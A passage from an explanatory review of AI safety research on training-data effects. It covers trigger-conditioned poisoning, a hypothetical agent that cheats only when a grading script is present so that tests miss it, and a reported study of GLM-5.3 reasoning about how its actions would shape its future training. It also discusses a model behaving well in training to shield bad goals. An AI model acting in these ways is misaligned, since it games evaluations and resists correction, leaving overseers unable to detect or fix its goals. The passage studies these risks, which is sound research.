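where a is the weight on the task, b the weight on the trigger, and the 3 reflects an assumption that the task is a stronger signal. If the total must be 1 and the learner prefers small weights, it chooses a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task gets 90% of the credit and the trigger 10%. A test on ordinary questions removes the task, so hardly any German appears. Clean examples show the task without German, which pushes a towards zero and b towards 1. (The numbers here are illustrative.)

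The bird names came from a book rather than a teacher model, so the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. It doesn't depend on LoRA either, since the digit experiment trained all the weights of a small network.

Clarke's result suggests that mixing old and new experience could sometimes confine a bad habit to specific situations instead of weakening it. For example, if an agent cheats only when a script grades its work, and its developers add logs of honest work on similar tasks, the agent may learn to cheat specifically when it sees a script. Tests without a script would then not reveal the cheating. Nobody has tested this with an agent's replayed experience. The clean data must also closely resemble the poisoned data. Unrelated instructions did not produce the effect, and adding them weakened it. Still, a developer who tests each batch of data separately could approve two batches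 that are harmful only when combined.

### A model that considers its own training

In all these experiments, researchers or an automatic rule decided what the learner trained on. An agent that understood the process might try to influence it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, during ordinary tests, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

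Højmark and Newman, of the safety organization Apollo Research, had not tried to produce this reasoning, and the test scenarios did not mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it developed from reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about tests during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has seen similar reasoning about tests in its own models, and notes that a model may recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that it will earn the reward by following every instruction.

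In the examples from GLM-5.3, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. The worry is that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training doesn't change those goals, and then pursue them later. This is an inference, because Højmark and Newman did not observe a model protecting bad goals. The transcripts also don't establish that GLM-5.3's choices changed any later version of it.

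An agent that maintains its own memory would have a more direct means of influence, because it decides which episodes to keep. The refund arithmetic applies here too. If an agent kept episodes of one habit twice as readily as others, and acted in proportion to what it had kept, the odds of that habit would double with every pass. This could happen without the agent writing anything false. Zhao and colleagues have shown that the choice of episodes can change how safely an agent acts, but in their experiment the researchers chose the episodes. No experiment described here has shown an agent selecting its own memories to preserve a goal.
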